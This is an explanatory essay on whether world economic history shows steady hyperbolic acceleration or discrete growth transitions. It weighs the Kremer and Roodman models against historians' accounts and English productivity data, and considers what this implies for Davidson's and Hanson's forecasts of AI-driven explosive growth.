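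Christiano provisionally accepts this. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he says the estimate for the year 1 could easily be off by a factor of two, "enough to totally kill any inference about growth rates". He now treats the population data for the years 1 to 1500 as nearly uninformative.

### Why Christiano still favours acceleration

He doesn't think discarding those data helps the other side much, because they also contain some of the best evidence against steady acceleration. Given gross world product in the year 1, Roodman's fitted formula predicts growth of about 0.16% a year, but his series shows only 0.04% a year over the next millennium. Anyone who rejects the data as too poor to show acceleration must also give up this shortfall as evidence against the formula.

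Christiano also thinks the disputed period is a smaller part of the evidence than its length suggests. He thinks growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, however long they take. In Roodman's series, GWP doubled about five times between 1 million and 10,000 BCE, a little over seven times between 10,000 BCE and 1500, and about seven times between 1500 and 2000. Counted this way, the five centuries after 1500 provide about as much evidence as the 11,500 years before them. Christiano estimates that changes in growth between 10,000 BCE and 1500 make up about a sixth of the total change in growth.

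Errors are much less likely to overturn comparisons across these longer periods. Even if there were only 10,000 people in 300,000 BCE, a hundredth of Deevey's figure, reaching 4 million by 10,000 BCE would have taken growth of only 0.002% a year. From then until 1500, growth averaged 0.041% a year in Kremer's figures, about twenty times as much. This comparison doesn't use the population in the year 1, so revising that figure wouldn't affect it.

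It is unclear whether growth rose steadily or jumped when farming began, so Christiano relies more on the period after 1500, where the data are better and growth kept rising for centuries. In Roodman's series, gross world product grew by about 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 0.8% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. After a slower period that included both world wars, growth reached 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973. To Christiano, this looks like continuous acceleration in the one period where Garfinkel trusts the data.

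Garfinkel replies that he doesn't trust the population estimates enough to support Christiano's argument. He is confident that the world grew much more between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but the population figures for most regions are still guesswork. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The total increase is reasonably secure, but Christiano's argument depends on the exact shape of the curve, which is still uncertain.

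The period also began with the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas to Europe and Asia, where farmers could grow them on land too poor for wheat or rice. Garfinkel says many people regard this as a major cause of the population surge that followed. China's population more than doubled in the 18th century, according to figures Christiano cites. But Garfinkel, drawing on histories of the Chinese economy, attributes much of the increase to new crops, expanding trade and newly cultivated land, with little technological innovation. If so, some of the acceleration came from a one-time transfer of plants rather than from a larger population having more ideas. Garfinkel concedes that the transfer could also count as a result of technological progress, since it depended on ocean-going ships.

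He also doubts that a gradual rise after 1500 counts against a one-time transition, because a transition that took several centuries and spread unevenly between countries would also produce a gradual rise in the world total. Christiano answers that a forecaster mainly wants to know whether growth is about to speed up. If conditions before the supposed turning point had already produced a great acceleration, he wants to explain and predict that acceleration.

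This answer makes Christiano's position depend less on the ancient data, but it also changes what he is defending. Growth after 1500 can show that large accelerations happen, but not that one formula with B near 0.55 has held since 10,000 BCE, and Roodman's date of 2047 depends on that formula having held. Roodman concedes that with data this bad, "it's not obvious that fancy math gives us more insight" than a verbal argument.

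Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Roodman's projection in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *A note on historical economic growth*, he calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth, and says he is far from confident of it. If better data ruled out the pattern, he would want a new extrapolation to replace Roodman's. He would still think AI could cause explosive growth, because that argument comes from economic theory, but he would consider the overall case somewhat weaker. He also thinks perfect data might show growth accelerating steadily in some periods and shifting abruptly from one rate to another in others.

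## Steady acceleration or a one-time change, and what AI forecasts take from each

Both sides agree that growth sped up enormously between 1500 and 1900. On the steady-acceleration view, the Industrial Revolution continued a trend that began with farming, and larger populations drove it throughout. On the one-time-transition view, economies began to grow in a different way during those centuries. World totals for the year 1 are too uncertain to settle this, but some of the other evidence is much better than the atlas.

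### What economic historians think changed

As far as Garfinkel could tell in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, most prominent economic historians favour a transition. One of them, Mokyr (2004), argues in *Long-term Economic growth and the History of Technology* that before about 1750 economies grew mainly through trade and better institutions. Regions specialised in what they did best, and secure property rights encouraged people to invest. Such growth could last for centuries, and it enriched imperial Rome and the medieval cities of Italy and Flanders. Technology mattered much less because, although medieval Europeans invented the mechanical clock and movable type, most people worked in farming, where methods improved very slowly.

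Mokyr's explanation is that craftsmen knew what worked without knowing why. They practised what he calls "engineering without mechanics", smelting iron and working the land with no science of metals or soils. If he is right, doubling the population in 1200 would not have doubled the rate of useful invention, though Kremer's model assumes it would have.

Robert Allen puts more weight on the demand for inventions. According to The Roots of Progress, Allen argues that people adopted many major inventions when and where prices made them profitable. Eighteenth-century Britain had high wages and cheap coal, so labour-saving spinning machines and coal-burning engines were worth developing there. In Garfinkel's summary of Allen, expanding trade had raised those wages, and work in trade and manufacturing had also spread literacy and numeracy.

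Both accounts concern one part of Europe, and Garfinkel thinks this is a problem for the steady-acceleration view. China had roughly 30 times Britain's population and was similarly advanced, yet historians typically think it made negligible technological progress in the same period. One set of estimates suggests that China's industrial sector shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. Differences in population also can't explain why South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

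Christiano answers that a noisy trend allows for local accidents. He guesses that someone using Roodman's model in the year 1000 would have had to allow an error of 500 to 1,000 years in predicting when the Industrial Revolution would happen. A lag of a few centuries between Britain and China is small by comparison, and he would bet on China innovating rapidly again within 500 years or so. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, but if the trend allows that much noise, almost nothing that happens in a single country can count as evidence against it.

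Kremer's theory also concerns populations that exchange ideas, and Britain was part of such a population. Mokyr lists paper and Arabic numerals among the things medieval Europe adopted from other societies. On this reading, the theory predicts that industry would start somewhere in Eurasia, but not in which country. The better test is to compare regions that had no contact at all.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

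Kremer compared five regions that rising seas separated around 10,000 BCE: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. He assumed that all five started with similar technology and that the larger ones started with more people. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced faster in the larger regions, and by 1500 they should have supported denser populations.

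| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.9 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming and cities. Australians and Tasmanians both lived by hunting and gathering, but the Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers, and the people of Flinders Island died out.

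These populations are also guesses, but large errors would leave the ranking mostly unchanged. Tripling the figure for the Americas gives 1.1 people per square kilometre, still less than a quarter of the Old World's density. Matching the Old World would take about 186 million people, far more than even the highest estimates. The numbers are too imprecise to rank Tasmania against Australia, so that part of the ranking depends on comparing their tools. Kremer reasoned from land area because nobody knows the starting populations.

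The bigger problem is that the comparison covers only five regions, which differ in much more than size. The Old World had more plants and animals suited to farming, and most of Australia is dry. Even if size was the cause, the comparison gives no value for B and doesn't show that progress was smooth, since a larger region might reach farming and then industry sooner in two jumps.

### Evidence of a break after 1600

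Roodman tested his own model for a break. He fitted it to GWP up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated the test for other dates, refitting the model each time. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles.

If the model were right, the 14 results would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, and the chance of finding three in a row above 90 anywhere among them would be about 1%. Roodman, who built the smooth model, concludes that 19th-century growth broke with the past. The run may be less unusual than the 1% figure suggests, because the model treats shocks as independent. Still, this is some of the best evidence for a transition.

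England has much better records than the world as a whole. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses them to estimate productivity, or how much an economy produces from given inputs, from 1250 to 1870. Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because labour was scarce. The population then recovered, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This suggests that productivity had not risen, because if it had, the same number of workers on the same land should have earned more.

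After that, wages and population began to rise together. The three economists estimate that productivity didn't grow before 1600, then grew by about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and by 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The start date is uncertain. Their simplest model gives a 59% probability that growth began before 1640.

This looks like a transition partly because of the method. Bouscasse and colleagues let average growth change twice, in 1810 and at one earlier date estimated from the data, so a gradual acceleration would also appear as steps. They also cannot rule out Kremer's slow early growth. His population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4% a decade, which is within their margin of error. At that rate, productivity would have risen by only 15% between 1250 and 1600.

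They also found that population responded very slowly to income. When incomes doubled, population growth rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. A sudden jump in productivity would therefore produce a gradual rise in population. This weakens Christiano's argument from the smooth curve after 1500, at least to the extent that the curve is based on population figures.

They also find that land became much less important once coal replaced energy from crops and wood. Before the Industrial Revolution, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54%, but by 1860 it would have raised it by only 0.29%. The scale exponent in Kremer's model, B, depends on this number, known as land's share. If each new idea adds a fixed amount to technology, B is 1 minus land's share, so it would have risen from 0.46 to 0.71. Growth would still have been hyperbolic in both periods, but with different exponents.

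### Which view is simpler?

Christiano thinks steady acceleration should be considered more likely before anyone looks at the data, because it is simpler. Three exponential periods require three growth rates and two dates of change, while a basic hyperbolic curve requires only two or three adjustable numbers. Extra numbers make almost any model fit the data better, so they should count against a model. He adds that people take the three-period story seriously mainly because of a popular intuition that farming and industry were revolutions. Anyone who distrusts guesswork about ancient populations should arguably distrust that intuition too.

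Garfinkel accepts that the historians' narratives have their own weaknesses, but finds it hard to believe that one formula covers societies so unlike each other. Before industry, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, information travelled at the speed of a horse or a ship, most people were uneducated and unfree, and organised research hardly existed. Christiano replies that a long list of differences weakens Garfinkel's case, because if many things affect growth and each changes in its own time, overall growth changes smoothly. A jump requires them to change together, which would need an explanation.

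Garfinkel answers that they apparently did change together, within a few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain why. Accounts like Allen's offer causal links, though Garfinkel admits they are never entirely satisfying. He also finds rising population unsatisfying as the underlying cause. Kremer's theory, if stretched in a way Garfinkel admits is unfair, implies that hunter-gatherers in 10,000 BCE would soon have been innovating faster than people do now if their population had somehow been as large as today's.

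Roodman objects that economists' definition of technology already includes institutions and culture, and that larger populations can experiment with more of those too. He also objects to models that add several exponentials together because, taken literally, they imply that the seeds of every later revolution were already growing 12,000 years ago but were too small to notice.

The economic historian Anton Howes offered an account that fits either view. Any single improvement has diminishing returns. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. A long growth curve is made up of many such curves that each flatten out. Growth looks exponential when improvements come close together, and the economy stagnates when they are far apart. The disagreement is then about what determines how often improvements come, which could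 be the number of people (Kremer), how well they understand nature (Mokyr) or the prices they face (Allen).

Simplicity is a fair reason to start with the smooth curve, but Roodman's test and the English evidence on land both cast doubt on the idea that one exponent lasted through the 19th century. Of the two, only the English evidence is independent of the ancient figures, because Roodman fitted the model to a series that starts in 10,000 BCE.

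### What Davidson's forecast needs

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) responds to the objection that economics rules out growth of 20–30% a year. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would push world growth to that rate by 2100. A sceptic could object that income per person in the richest economies has grown by only about 2% a year since 1900. Economists in one survey expected growth to average about 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. But the survey included growth data only from 1900 on.

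Davidson gives three arguments for taking explosive growth seriously, and they depend on the ancient data to very different degrees.

The argument from feedback between ideas and population relies most on the ancient data. Davidson thinks a loop like the one in Kremer's model drove growth until about 1880, with new ideas raising output, higher output supporting more people, and more people producing more ideas. The demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries grow richer, then broke the loop. Growth in the richest economies soon stopped accelerating, and it has continued at a steady rate because the number of researchers kept growing while ideas became harder to find.

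AI that could do people's work, including research, would restore the feedback loop, because extra output would pay for more AI systems. Since the old loop produced accelerating growth, Davidson expects by default that the new one would too.

The ancient figures support this by suggesting that the old loop accelerated growth for thousands of years. Without them, Davidson could still cite the acceleration of the past 300 years, but a one-time transition could explain that equally well. Even perfect ancient data wouldn't give us the most important number, the strength of an AI loop. That depends on what it costs to build and run an artificial researcher and on how quickly ideas get harder to find, whereas Roodman's B of 0.55 describes a loop that ran through births and harvests. Roodman's date of 2047 can't show when such AI will arrive either, because his formula assumes that the loop is already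 running.

**Machines in place of workers.** This argument needs no ancient data. In standard growth models, adding machines without adding workers brings diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26%. But if machines can do everything workers do, doubling the machines doubles output, and

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

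Suppose a fully automated economy invests a quarter of its output, each dollar of capital produces 33 cents a year, and 5% of capital wears out annually. The economy grows about 3.3% a year. To grow 30%, it would need each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year. Full automation alone is therefore not enough in this example. Technology also has to improve, or machines have to become much cheaper. If the machines also do research, technology improves faster as their number grows, and growth accelerates.

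The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticizes this step, both in Davidson's work and in later models by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. It argues that the results follow trivially from "knife-edge" assumptions. Suppose output is proportional to capital raised to some power. If that power is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to normal, but if it is above 1, output accelerates toward infinity.

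This is a good reason to ignore the infinities, but a weaker reason to dismiss decades of very fast growth. With a power of 0.95, multiplying the economy's capital a hundredfold would reduce output per unit of capital by only about 21%. Davidson also discusses a more serious worry, that a few tasks might be hard to automate and hold back everything else. Evidence about what AI systems can do would help settle that, unlike Bronze Age population figures.

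Davidson's last argument, from ignorance, is that growth has risen a great deal before for reasons nobody fully understands, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise. The argument requires only that growth was once much slower, which nobody disputes. It supports giving explosive growth some probability but doesn't show how much.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain". He also considers stagnation highly plausible, since slower population growth will probably slow the growth in the number of researchers.

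### If growth comes in jumps

Forecasters who reject steady acceleration can still draw on history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) describes the past as three periods of exponential growth and asks what a fourth would look like.

| Growth mode | Became dominant | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years |
| Farming | about 4900 BCE | 909 years |
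| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years |

The date for industry is late because the changeover is slow and, in this model, still under way. That is why the doubling time in the table is shorter than the roughly 15 years the economy was taking to double. The three modes fit Hanson's output series with an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, but they use more adjustable numbers.

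Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next mode is faster by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson expects such a change within the next century, if faster modes are possible. One of his methods gave 1976 and 1996, which had already passed, while others gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

One of the three ratios behind the two-week forecast compares the growth of the early human population with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, so the near agreement of the ratios makes the forecast look more precise than it is. From 10,000 BCE, Hanson uses De Long's series, and so relies indirectly on the atlas. He has only two population estimates for the long period before that. He concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor". This alternative to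 Roodman's curve therefore depends on the ancient numbers at least as much as the curve does. Roodman points out that it doesn't avoid a singularity either, because the next revolution could be followed by another within days.

Garfinkel draws a more modest conclusion from the same history. He thinks that if growth has jumped twice, the chance of at least one more jump should be above 50% on a simple outside view, though the exact figure depends on one's starting assumptions. But this estimate has no time limit, and a forecast for this century depends heavily on how one measures the time between jumps.

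If jumps come at a constant rate per year, two in 12,000 years imply about a 1% chance of another by 2100. But output doubled only about 15 times in that period. If jumps come at a constant rate per doubling, and the economy grows by 2.5% a year until then, the chance is about 30%. Two events are very little evidence, and neither method is obviously right. But errors in the ancient data hardly affect the second figure. If the world had twice as many people in 10,000 BCE as the atlas estimates, output would have doubled one fewer time, and the chance would rise by about two percentage points.
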